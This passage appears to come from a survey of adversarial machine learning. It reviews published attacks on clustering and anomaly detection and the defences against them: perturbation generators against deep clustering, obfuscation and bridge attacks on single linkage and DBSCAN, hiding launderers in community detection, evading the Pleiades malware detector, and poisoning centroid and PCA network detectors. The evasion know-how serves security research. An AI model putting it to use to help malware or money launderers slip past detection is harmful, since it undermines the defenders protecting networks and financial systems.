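They train a generator, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation, instead of optimising δ for each image. The generator's training loss rewards a large change in the cluster probabilities and penalises perturbations over the budget. They also train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish altered images from real ones, and train the generator to produce altered images that the discriminator classifies as real. The trained generator can alter any similar image without further queries.

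Chhabra and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the dataset and sees the cluster probabilities but not the model. Training the generator took thousands of queries, each with a batch of 256 images, so the attacker would typically have to submit well over half a million images. Training also normally requires gradients through the clustering network, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. They describe their method as derivative-free, but it isn't clear from the loss they give how the generator learns from outputs alone.

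The table shows clustering accuracy before and after the attack. Accuracy is the share of images grouped correctly under the best matching of clusters to true classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes here, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79% → 10% | 43% → 7% | 85% → 12% |
| MiCE | 83% → 44% | 44% → 20% | 62% → 43% |
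| NNM | 84% → 41% | 48% → 15% | 81% → 25% |
| SCAN | 82% → 48% | 51% → 14% | 79% → 22% |
| SPICE | 92% → 36% | 54% → 15% | 94% → 16% |
| RUC | 90% → 33% | 53% → 26% | 87% → 30% |

Every model lost much of its accuracy, including SPICE and RUC, the two best at the time. But the table doesn't show which model is the most robust, because the attack budgets differ. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 5.54 for MiCE and 15.37 for NNM. Chhabra and colleagues also list a "clamping" value for each attack, apparently the largest change to a single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, it ranges from 0.03 for CC to 0.3 for NNM. If these values are on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 is about 77 brightness levels, nearly ten times the usual budget of 8 for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

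In most cases, the altered images ended up in a few clusters. SPICE put most of its altered STL-10 images in the cluster that had held the cats. CC's accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 is what we would expect if all the images were in one cluster. An attack can evidently move very different images into the same cluster, which is encouraging for a targeted attacker. However, the attackers didn't choose this cluster, and the results don't show whether they could have moved the same images into any other.

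The choice of measure also favours this kind of collapse. In an example from Chhabra and colleagues, four images in clusters 1, 2, 3 and 4 move to clusters 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every image has changed cluster, but normalised mutual information, one of their measures of clustering quality, still gives a perfect score. They argue from this that losses designed for classifiers are unsuitable for clustering. That's reasonable if the attacker wants to make the groups useless. But if a security company treats everything in cluster 1 as harmless software, an attacker who gets malware into cluster 1 has succeeded, whatever the score, and a loss for a target class is what they need. Chhabra and colleagues describe such an attack on malware analysis as a possible use of their method, but their experiments don't measure it.

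They also compared the generator with SPSA, a gradient-estimating attack on classifiers that treats the predicted cluster as the correct label. With 400 queries for each attack, SPICE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40% under the generator and 78% under SPSA. They attribute the difference to the loss, but one attack's perturbation budget was in L2 and the other's in L∞, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the budget.

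### Transfer to a commercial service

Images altered to attack one clustering network often worked on others too, but not reliably. On CIFAR-10, images made to attack CC reduced MiCE's accuracy from 83% to 44%, but SPICE's only from 92% to 91%.

Chhabra and colleagues then attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by the person they show. It returns only the groups, so they trained the generator against CC as a surrogate. They uploaded ten photographs of each of 28 people and repeated the test ten times with different photographs. The average normalised mutual information fell from 0.97 to 0.62. In the examples they show, most of the faces ended up in two groups.

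Face++ groups the photographs in an album when the user asks, so it probably re-fits at least its last step. Here, the attackers altered every photograph in the album, which a real attacker may not be able to do.

It's also unclear why the attack transferred. The surrogate grouped faces with an accuracy of only 18%. The generator may have found a weakness that the two systems share, or the perturbations may have made faces harder to recognise. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't report one for Face++.

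### Defences

RUC, one of the six networks in the table, was also a test of adversarial training. It is an add-on that retrains an existing model, in this case SCAN, partly on altered images. The retraining helped, since RUC generally needed larger perturbations than the other models before its accuracy collapsed. But its designers had considered only simple gradient attacks borrowed from classifiers, and a generator trained against RUC still reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 33%.

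The second defence was SSD, an anomaly detector that learns without labels what normal images look like and flags those with unusual features. On average, it caught 12% of the altered images on CIFAR-10, 19% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on STL-10. The rate ranged from 1% for images made against RUC on CIFAR-10 to 38% for those made against NNM on CIFAR-100. SSD used a "95 percentile cutoff". If this means that it also flags 5% of clean images, it flagged the images made against RUC on CIFAR-10 less often than clean ones.

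In 2022, Chhabra and colleagues wrote that no certified defences existed for deep clustering models. But randomised smoothing only needs a fixed function that assigns each input to one of several outputs, whether or not that function was learned from labels. It should therefore also certify that no perturbation within some radius will make a deep clustering network put an image in a particular target cluster. With stored centroids, the distance formula already provides such a guarantee. Neither method can guarantee that the image's original cluster was sensible.

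## Hiding chosen samples in a chosen cluster

When a clustering algorithm runs again on the altered data, the borders between clusters can move. An attacker who wants to hide samples in another cluster therefore has to move them there without splitting that cluster or merging it with another one.

### Fringes and bridges

Dutrisac and Skillicorn had already described two ways of hiding records. One is the fringe cluster, a small group of records close enough to the edge of a normal cluster that the algorithm counts them as part of it.

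The other method is a bridge. The attacker adds records in the gap between two clusters, and the algorithm merges the clusters.

To form a fringe cluster, the attacker has to control the features of the hidden records. A bridge can leave those records unchanged, but it merges everything at one end with everything at the other. This may be acceptable to an attacker who only wants to hide the records among others. But an obfuscation attack is supposed to leave the other clusters unchanged, and a bridge between two existing clusters merges them.

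### Moving 3s in among the 6s

The obfuscation attack of Biggio and colleagues turns the fringe idea into an optimisation problem, in which the attacker minimises the co-membership distance to a target clustering. Each sample $a_i$ has its own budget, so its altered version $a'_i$ must satisfy $\|a_i-a'_i\|_2\le d_{\max}$. Solving this exactly would mean running the clustering algorithm on a huge number of candidates, so they use a shortcut:

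1. For each sample $a_i$, find the nearest member $d_i$ of the target cluster.
2. Move $a_i$ along the straight line towards $d_i$ until it has used up the budget or arrived.

In symbols, $a'_i = a_i + \alpha(d_i - a_i)$ with $\alpha = \min(1,\ d_{\max}/\|d_i-a_i\|_2)$. For example, a sample at $a_i = (6, 8)$ is 10 units from its nearest target member at $d_i = (0, 0)$. With a budget of $d_{\max} = 4$, it moves to $a'_i = (3.6, 4.8)$.

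The shortcut never runs the clustering algorithm. It only needs to know which points belong to the target cluster.

They tested it on single-linkage clustering of MNIST digits. The data contained 330 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 6, plus 100 images of the digit 3, which the attacker wanted to hide among the 6s. The target clustering therefore had three clusters: one for the 0s, one for the 1s, and one for the 6s and 3s. The attacker knew the data and the algorithm completely.

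Two choices in the set-up affect how we should read the results. The researchers drew the images from the 700 of each digit that were closest to that digit's average, so the four groups were much tidier than MNIST as a whole. They also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by cutting the tree, for each attack, into whatever number of clusters came closest to the clustering with the original 3s. A real analyst couldn't do this without knowing what the 3s looked like before the attack.

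With a small budget, the algorithm still found four clusters, one for each digit. As the budget grew, the favourable cut split the 3s into two or three clusters to keep them separate from the 6s. At a $d_{\max}$ of about 3 to 4, the algorithm returned three clusters and the distance to the target clustering, averaged over five runs, was almost zero, so the attack succeeded despite the defender's advantage.

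A budget of 4 corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 36 brightness levels. A change this large is easy to see, but the altered digit in their example still looks much more like a 3 than a 6. The size is also in the same range as the changes Kos and colleagues needed to make an autoencoder rebuild the wrong digit.

When the same researchers tried instead to do as much damage as possible, adding about two images (0.2% of the data) was enough to split three clusters of digits into 100, the most they allowed. But hardly any images were clustered with images of a different digit.

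### Why a larger budget made it worse

Once $d_{\max}$ went above 4, the number of clusters rose back to four and some of the 3s were separate again. Biggio and colleagues explain that at a budget of 3 or 4, some of the altered 3s were in the gap between the two digits and acted as bridges connecting the remaining 3s to the 6s. With a larger budget, these images moved closer to the 6s and the gap reopened.

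For example, suppose single linkage puts two points in the same cluster if they are at most 10 apart or connected by a chain of points with steps of at most 10. The target cluster is shaped like a U, with its tips at 0 and 33 on a line and its other members far from the line. The attacker has samples at 11 and 17 on the line. The first is closer to the tip at 0 and the second to the tip at 33, so the shortcut moves them in opposite directions.

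| Budget | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 and 17 | The samples form their own cluster |
| 2 | 9 and 19 | Both join the target cluster |
| 4 | 7 and 21 | Only the first is in the target cluster |
| 6 | 5 and 23 | Both join the target cluster |

At a budget of 2, the second sample is still 14 from its own tip, but it connects to the cluster through the first sample, which is within 10 of both the second sample and the other tip. At a budget of 4, the two samples are 14 apart, so the second is no longer connected. It needs a budget of 6 to join the cluster without the first.

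The shortcut does worse with the larger budget because it always moves each sample by the full amount. The best attack with a budget of 5 is at least as good as the best with a budget of 3, since an attacker who may move each sample by up to 5 may also move it by only 3. An attacker who can run the algorithm could try several step lengths and keep the best one. The problem also goes away with a large enough budget, because every digit 3 then becomes an exact copy of a 6.

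Something similar can happen to an attacker who overshoots a class in a classifier, but there the outcome depends on the sample's own position, whereas in clustering it depends on where the other altered samples have gone. Biggio and colleagues point out that a smarter attacker could exploit this by altering only a few of the 3s to form a bridge. They didn't test how few would be enough.

### The same move under four algorithms

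Single linkage is an easy victim because only the nearest pair of points counts. For the points 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11, we can compare how far the point at 9 has to move to join {1, 2, 4} if the algorithm runs again each time:

| Algorithm | Distance to move |
|---|---|
| Single linkage, cut into two clusters | 1.5 |
| Complete linkage, cut into two clusters | 2 |
| DBSCAN, radius 2 and minimum count 3 | 3 |
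| k-means, started from 1 and 2 | 3.78 |

(In the first, second and fourth rows, the point has to go slightly further to avoid a tie.)

With single linkage, the point only has to be closer to 4 than to 11. Complete linkage uses the distance to the furthest member of a cluster, which for the lower group is the point at 1, but the moving point still only has to drop below 7. It is then less than 3 from the point at 4, so the algorithm merges those two before 4 can join 1 and 2. The pair then joins 1 and 2. In DBSCAN, the point at 9 starts out as noise. When it reaches 6, the point at 4 has three points within its radius and becomes a core point, which brings the moving point into the cluster.

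The order of the four could be different for other data, but the example shows that the attacker can't work out the necessary budget from the distance between clusters alone.

The effect of a bridge depends even more on the algorithm. If someone adds a point at 6.5 to the original five, single linkage with a cut at height 3 merges everything into one cluster. Complete linkage still keeps the two groups apart up to a height of 10, but with a cut at height 5, the added point splits the lower group by separating 4 from 1 and 2.

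Biggio and Roli (2014), in *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, designed a separate attack for this algorithm and found it effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. The attack was meant to damage the clustering, so we can learn little from it about how hard it is to hide a chosen sample.

Biggio and colleagues expected algorithms that use averages or estimates of density to resist poisoning better than single linkage, but not necessarily obfuscation. Their doubt about obfuscation is reasonable, because a sample that has become an exact copy of a target member will share a cluster with it under any of these four algorithms, leaving aside ties. The choice of algorithm affects how far the attacker has to move a sample toward the target member. It also affects how the target cluster changes when many copies arrive at once, because they can move its centroid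 or create new core points.

### Merging chosen clusters in DBSCAN

DBSCAN forms clusters from chains of core points, so a bridge also works on it if the bridge's points are dense enough. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) built such bridges against AnDarwin, a tool for finding plagiarised Android apps. Its dataset contained 265,000 apps from 17 markets. AnDarwin groups apps that share most of their code, and a cluster with apps by more than one author probably contains a copied app.

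The attacker picks two clusters and connects them by adding a row of fake apps, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer call data mines. AnDarwin represents an app as a set of features and compares two apps by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold $T$.

Suppose $T$ is 0.8 and the attacker wants to connect two apps with 90 features each and none in common. Replacing 10 features of the first app with 10 from the second gives a mine that shares 80 features with the original, out of 100 that occur in either. The similarity is exactly 0.8. Nine such replacements turn one app into the other, so the bridge needs eight mines. In general, the number is

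$$\frac{1+T}{1-T}-1$$

This works for a minimum count of 2 or 3, because each mine has a neighbour on either side. For a higher minimum, the mines have to be closer together. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer replace $T$ in the formula with $T^{2/(\text{MinPts}-1)}$, where MinPts is the minimum count. With a minimum of 5, the bridge in our example takes 17 mines. The attacker may also need up to 10 more mines, twice the minimum count, to ensure that the apps at both ends are core points.

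If one app is much larger than the other, the attacker first has to build up the smaller one. The number of extra mines this takes grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio, and is about ten when one app has ten times as many features as the other.

An attacker who can upload apps automatically could manage these numbers. The apps also don't have to do anything in particular. Crussell and Kegelmeyer refer to the gap between analysing a program and running it, and since AnDarwin takes its features from an app's code, an attacker could presumably supply most of those features with code that never runs.

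They tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters with 1,394 apps in total. A few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. They also checked for side effects by adding one bridge at a time and counting the clusters. Each bridge should lower the count by exactly one, and none lowered it by more. They attributed this to the sparse feature space, where a bridge is unlikely to pass near a third cluster. In denser data, a bridge might merge clusters that the attacker never chose.

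So the attacker can choose precisely which clusters to merge. But Crussell and Kegelmeyer's scenario is what they call a confidence attack, in which the attacker produces so many false alarms that the defender wastes time on them or stops trusting the tool. A plagiarist who wants to hide a copied app from AnDarwin has to separate it from the original. Using the same method to connect the copy to an unrelated cluster would leave it in the same cluster as the original, and that cluster would now contain even more authors.

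Raising $T$ or the minimum count defends against the attack by making bridges longer, but it also makes AnDarwin miss plagiarised apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer instead train a classifier to recognise mines by how much of an outlier each point is, and remove the points it flags before clustering again. The defender trains the classifier on a simulated attack with a presumed number of merges. Simulating as few as five merges led to near-perfect recovery, and the defence worked as long as the real attack involved more merges than presumed.

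Recovery was less stable when the attacker had merged many clusters, starting with those that contained the largest number of original apps. In these tests, the defender always knew the order in which the attacker chose clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer say it would be more realistic to train on one order and test on another, but they leave that for later work.

### Changing edges instead of features

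Social networks and payment records consist of connections, or edges, between people, and clustering the people is called community detection. The attacker adds or deletes edges, so the natural budget is the number of edges changed, a kind of L0 norm.

Many algorithms look for the grouping with the highest modularity, which compares the number of edges inside each community with the number we would expect by chance:

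$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number of edges inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of its members' degrees. A person's degree is the number of edges they have.

Suppose that A, B and C launder money and all deal with one another, as do three ordinary customers, D, E and F. The only link between the groups is a payment between C and D. The grouping {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} has a modularity of 0.357. Moving C to the customers' group would lower it to 0.122, so the algorithm easily separates the launderers from the customers.

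C can join the customers by deleting its edges to A and B, which makes the modularity 0.32 with C among the customers and 0.22 with C among the launderers. An image loses nothing when its pixels change, but without these edges C can no longer launder money with A or B. If C wants to stay in touch with B, deleting the edge to A and adding one to E isn't quite enough (0.194 against 0.204), but adding another to F is (0.180 against 0.117). Keeping one accomplice therefore takes three changes instead of two.

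*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) gives a general formulation in which the attacker wants to keep a set of people from being detected as a community or as part of one, and makes small changes to the graph that worsen detection of that set as much as possible. Its example is again a payment network, where deleting a single edge moves two money launderers from the same community into different ones. The paper calls a detection method robust if its results on the original and altered graphs are close.

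An attacker with this goal starts with a fixed set of launderers but doesn't care which other community they end up in, so the attack is untargeted by the standard used for classifiers.

Li, Rong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals*, pursue the same goal without access to the detection system. They train two models in turn. One generates altered graphs within limits on how much may change, and the other, a surrogate for the detection system, tries to detect communities in them. The altered graphs also worked against other learning-based detection models. Attacks that cause any wrong label transfer between classifiers much more readily than attacks that cause a chosen one. Hiding is easier for the same reason, since the victim and the surrogate don't have to agree on the new community. Li and colleagues see uses in protecting privacy in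 social networks and in understanding how people camouflage suspicious transactions.

Nagaraja's earlier paper, *The impact of unlinkability on adversarial community detection*, reverses the roles, with the adversary conducting surveillance and community members trying to protect themselves. Nagaraja used a real social network to study how much of it an adversary must observe to identify who belongs to which community, and found that choosing whom to watch is more efficient than wiretapping people at random. For people trying to hide, this means that edges the observer never sees can matter as much as edges they alter themselves.

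### Hiding malware in a crowd of failed lookups

The most detailed test of a graph attack comes from network security. Some malware finds its controller by generating hundreds of domain names a day and trying them until one works. Most of these lookups fail, and a commercially deployed system called Pleiades uses the failures to detect infections. It builds a graph that connects each computer to the non-existent domains it has looked up, clusters the domains, and then uses a classifier to decide which malware family, if any, produced each cluster.

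*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* describes two attacks on a reimplementation of Pleiades. The data came from a telecommunications company and covered an average of 262,000 computers and 1.8 million domains that failed to resolve each day. The attacker can't change the domains' features directly, because those depend on the whole graph, but controls which domains the infected computers look up.

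In the noise attack, the malware pairs each domain it really uses with a harmless-looking one and looks up both from the same computers. The two have identical connections, so the clustering can't separate them, and the malware's cluster fills with harmless-looking domains. The classifier mislabelled one of 267 malware clusters before the attack and all of them afterwards, even though the attacker knew nothing about the rest of the network and had made up the extra domains from common English words. The attack also works against other ways of clustering the graph. With a modularity method, the share of correctly labelled clusters fell from 80% to 2%, and with node2vec, which learns coordinates for each node from random walks, it fell from 89% to 0.8%.

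The extra lookups barely made the infected computers stand out more, because about 91% of these computers were already among the 5% with the most failed lookups.

Retraining the classifier on clusters with this kind of noise restored its accuracy to 98% for both alternative methods. The clustering still mixed the domains, and the classifier had only learned to recognise the mixture. The false alarm rate rose for most families, from 0.3% to 1.6% for one of them.

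The other attack is closer to obfuscation, because the domains move into a cluster that the attacker can predict. Pleiades uses a form of spectral clustering that keeps only a limited number of singular vectors, the directions that account for most of the structure in the graph. Small groups contribute little to these directions, so the method puts them together in one cluster of tens of thousands of domains, which practitioners call the "death star". The classifier cannot extract useful information from this cluster. To join it, the attacker uses fewer domains or has fewer infected computers look up each one, which makes their group look small.

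The researchers tried this with 10 infected computers and 618 domains of one malware family. They counted an attack as successful only if every remaining domain joined the death star or a cluster that the classifier failed to recognise. An attacker who knew nothing about the rest of the network and picked the numbers at random would have succeeded in about 75% of the possible configurations.

The attacker loses redundancy, since the malware has fewer ways to reach its controller. The paper measures redundancy by density, the share of all possible pairs of an infected computer and an original domain that are connected, which was 0.48 before the attack. The table shows the highest density at which the domains still joined the death star.

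| Singular vectors kept | Highest density | Density lost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The standard way of choosing the number of vectors gave 35. At that setting, the attacker could hide by cutting the number of domains from 618 to 380 and having all ten computers look up every one, and would end up better connected than before. With 200 vectors, the attacker could keep only 60 domains. The paper concludes that the attacker loses more as the number of vectors rises, but in its own figures the loss falls again at 300, so a defender would have to test each setting.

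Hiding was also easier in a larger network, because the same group makes up a smaller part of it. This helps an attacker who has to practise on a surrogate smaller than the real network. The researchers used data from a US university with 8,782 computers as the surrogate, and every configuration that joined the death star there also joined it in the much larger real network. An attacker who practised on a network larger than the real one could underestimate how much they had to give up to hide.

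Modularity methods don't lose small groups in this way, because they treat even a single connected pair as a separate community. To evade them, each infected computer would need its own algorithm for generating domains, which the researchers considered too great a burden on the attacker to be worth testing. They still expected defenders to prefer spectral methods and node2vec, which produce cleaner clusters when nobody is attacking. Against node2vec, the attack was guaranteed to succeed only if the attacker kept at most 40 domains or had a single computer look up each one, although about 71% of random configurations still worked. Simple defences reduced the success rate of an attacker without knowledge of the network from 75% to 25%.

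## Moving an anomaly detector until it accepts a chosen point

The malware and the money launderers above had to change their features or connections to hide in another cluster. If a detector keeps learning from new data, an attacker may be able to move the region it treats as normal without changing the sample. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how many points an attacker must add to do this to one of the simplest such detectors.

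### The best point to insert

The detector starts with $n$ harmless points, their mean $c$ and a fixed radius $r$. It accepts a new point $x$ if $\|x-c\|\le r$ and then updates the mean. Otherwise it flags $x$ as an anomaly and leaves the mean unchanged. Detectors of this kind monitor network traffic, where the normal pattern changes with the time of day, so a fixed mean would soon be out of date.

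The attacker wants the detector to accept a point $A$ outside the sphere, such as a web request that exploits a flaw in a server. They can send new points but can't delete or change stored ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows the current mean, because anyone who can listen to the same traffic can estimate it.

If the detector forgets nothing, a new point $x$ that brings the total to $N$ moves the mean by $(x-c)/N$. Let $a$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $c$ towards $A$. The mean then gets closer to $A$, measured along this direction, by

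$$\frac{(x-c)\cdot a}{N}\ \le\ \frac{r}{N}$$

The limit holds because the detector discards any point more than $r$ from the mean. Only $x=c+ra$ reaches the limit, so the best point is at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the mean to the target. The largest possible step is the same wherever the mean is, so taking the best step each time is also the best overall plan.

Suppose the mean is at (0, 0), the radius is 5 and the target is (6, 8), which is 10 away. The best point to insert is (3, 4), which is on the edge in the direction of the target. Inserting (5, 0), which is also on the edge, would move the mean only 60% as far towards the target. Once the mean reaches (3, 4), the target is 5 away and the detector accepts it.

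The attack also changes the detector's decisions on other points, because the whole sphere moves. The detector now rejects (−1, −1), which used to be well inside the accepted region.

### What forgetting costs

The displacement $D$ is the distance the mean has moved towards the target, divided by the radius $r$. In the example, the attacker needs $D = 1$ because the target is one radius outside the sphere.

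If the detector forgets nothing, each step is smaller than the last. After $i$ inserted points,

$$D=\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\ \le\ \ln\left(1+\frac in\right)$$

Nelson and Joseph studied this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof. Solving the bound for $i$ gives $i\ge n(e^D-1)$, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the displacement. With $n$ = 1,000, the bound gives a minimum of 1,719 points to move the mean by one radius, and adding up the fractions gives 1,720.

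But a detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore also study detectors that keep $n$ constant by removing something whenever they accept a point. In the simplest version, the new point replaces one copy of the current mean. Every step then has length $r/n$, so $D=i/n$, and 1,000 points are enough to move the mean by one radius. Removing a stored point at random gives the same result on average.

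Kloft and Laskov treat a detector that drops its oldest point as essentially equivalent, but it is easier to attack. At first, the detector drops harmless points from around the original mean. Replacing one with a point at the far edge moves the mean by more than $r/n$, and the displacement grows as $(1+1/n)^i-1$ until all the original points are gone. The table compares the three rules for $n$ = 1,000, assuming the attacker always inserts the point at the edge and the oldest points leave in no particular order.

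| Displacement, in radii | Nothing forgotten | Mean replaced | Oldest point dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 100 | 96 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,393 | 2,000 | about 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,096 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |

For a target just outside the sphere, the rule hardly matters. For distant targets, forgetting makes the attack much easier.

A detector could instead drop the stored point nearest to the new one, which seems safer because inserted points would tend to replace one another. For each stored point $x_j$, the attacker then finds the accepted position furthest towards the target among those closer to $x_j$ than to any other stored point. They insert the candidate that moves the mean most.

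Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 stored points and 500 inserted ones. The displacement still grew linearly, and faster when the data had more dimensions. In two dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that never discards points, but in 100 dimensions it was faster than against one that replaces the mean.

They explain the trend with a rough geometric argument. If the regions around $n$ stored points were equal balls that filled the sphere, each would have a radius of about $r\,n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For 100 points, that is 0.1$r$ in two dimensions and 0.95$r$ in 100, so an inserted point can be much further from the one it replaces in 100 dimensions. The argument doesn't explain why the attack overtakes the one on the replaced mean.

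### When the attacker sends only part of the data

So far, every new point has come from the attacker. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that the other points are harmless and have the original mean as their average. The harmless points pull the detector's mean back toward the original, more strongly the further it has moved.

The mean stops moving, on average, when it equals the average of the incoming points. If we measure from the original mean in radii, the attacker's points are at $D+1$ and the harmless ones average 0, so

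$$D=\nu(D+1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement never exceeds this value when each new point replaces the mean. An attacker who sends 5% of the data can move the mean by 0.053 radii, one who sends 20% can move it by 0.25, and one who sends half can move it by one radius. If the target is further outside the sphere than this limit, the attack fails however long it continues. (The paper prints this condition the wrong way round.) Random fluctuations could carry the mean past the limit, but they become negligible when $n$ is large.

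Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the exponential bound covers an attacker who sends every point. The balance between the two kinds of points gives the same limit if the detector drops its oldest point instead of the mean.

The proof assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point, even after the mean has moved. In practice, it would start to reject some on the far side, and those points would no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of harmless points, it returns to an earlier safe state. The limit then becomes

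$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058, only slightly above 0.053. The proof also requires the harmless data to be symmetric around the original mean in the direction of the attack.

To use the safeguard, the defender has to know how many of the rejected points are harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate this rate reliably.

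### Attacks hidden in web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, together with 20 real exploits. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. The exploits were all close to the accepted region, 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside it.

An attacker who needs a request with particular features still has to build one. Kloft and Laskov did this by joining pieces of existing requests in roughly the right proportions, which makes the result conspicuously long. The attacker can put the joined text in a part of the request that the server ignores.

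In the first test, the attacker sent all the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests and dropped the nearest one each time a new one arrived. The mean moved about half as fast as the formula for a replaced mean predicts, which the paper attributes to the approximations needed to build real requests. Even so, the attacker had to overwrite only 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or about 5 to 88.

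For an attacker who sends only part of the data, the formula gives a minimum share of $D/(1+D)$. This ranged from 5.5% for the closest exploit to 15.2% for the furthest. Simulated attacks on a detector that replaces its mean agreed well with these predictions:

| Exploit | Predicted minimum share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest (ALT-N WebAdmin) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
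| Furthest (IIS WebDAV) | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

Kloft and Laskov argue that sending this much traffic to a highly visible site would probably be prohibitively expensive. But the institute received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed to add only about 840 a day for the closest exploit and 2,600 for the furthest. The bound therefore protects busy sites much better than quiet ones.

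### Teaching a detector to expect an attack

The second well-studied case is a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to learn how normal network traffic varies. It measures the traffic on every link and finds the few directions with the most variance. It then removes the part of each new measurement that lies along these directions and raises an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, is too large.

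In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) consider an attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along a particular route. In the week before the attack, while the detector collects training data, the attacker sends varying amounts of useless traffic, or chaff, along the same route, so the detector learns that traffic there normally varies a lot.

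Suppose a network has two links, whose traffic varies independently with variances of 4 and 1, and the detector keeps one direction. It keeps the direction of the first link. A flood that adds 10 units to both links then leaves a residual of 10, all from the second link. If the attacker adds chaff with a variance of 3 to both links at once, the covariance matrix changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}7&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

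The direction with the most variance turns 32 degrees towards the flood's direction, and the same flood now leaves a residual of only 3.2. The variance outside the main direction has also risen from 1 to 2.1, so normal residuals are larger and the detector will set a higher alarm threshold.

Like the attack on the moving mean, this attack leaves the chosen event unaltered. However, it makes the detector more tolerant of any flood along the route, so the attacker chooses a direction rather than a single point.

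Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on data from Abilene, a US research network, with traffic measured on 54 links every five minutes. The more effective of their two methods added chaff only when traffic was above average, and added more as traffic rose. The miss rate is the share of floods that the detector fails to detect.

| Poisoning | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One week, 4% extra traffic on the route's links | About 8% |
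| One week, 10% extra traffic on the route's links | 24% |
| Three weeks, with traffic rising 5% a week | 50% |

The three-week version works because the detector retrains every week. Before retraining, it removes detected anomalies from the training data, but each week of poisoning makes it accept more chaff the next week. Keeping more principal components did not solve the problem.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) replace PCA with PCA-GRID, which looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) instead of a large variance. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Changing the 5 to 100 raises the variance to 1,522 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. *ANTIDOTE* also sets the alarm threshold with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large residuals than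 the normal distribution used for the original threshold.

They report that moderate amounts of chaff made the original detector perform almost like a random one, while the new detector was much more robust on nearly all routes. It performed about as well as the original on clean data. An attacker who alters more than half of the measurements can still move the median as far as they like.

### Do the bounds hold for neural networks?

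Kloft and Laskov's proofs use only distances and inner products, so their limits on displacement also hold for the mean of features computed by a fixed function. That function could be a trained neural encoder, as long as the encoder stays fixed and the detector updates only the mean of its outputs.

The attack may be harder, because the attacker needs an input whose features lie at the edge of the accepted region, and such an input may not exist. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes this as a strong disadvantage for the attacker. The bounds would still hold, but they would overestimate what the attacker can do.

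The proof fails if the encoder also learns from the new data, because one inserted point can then change the features of every other point, including the target, and its effect is no longer limited to $r/n$. There seems to be no comparable bound for this case.

The evidence on neural detectors is experimental. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* reports that contaminated training data harmed a deep autoencoder less than a detector based on principal components. This doesn't show how well the autoencoder would resist an attacker who wants it to accept one particular point. In related work, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) also empirically studies attacks, in this case on methods for noticing that malware has changed since a detector was trained.

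## Moving unaltered points into another cluster

An attacker can make an anomaly detector accept a sample without altering it, by moving the region the detector treats as normal. A similar attack works on clustering algorithms that are rerun on altered data. Altering one point can move the border between two clusters far enough that unaltered points change cluster. Researchers call these spill-over points.

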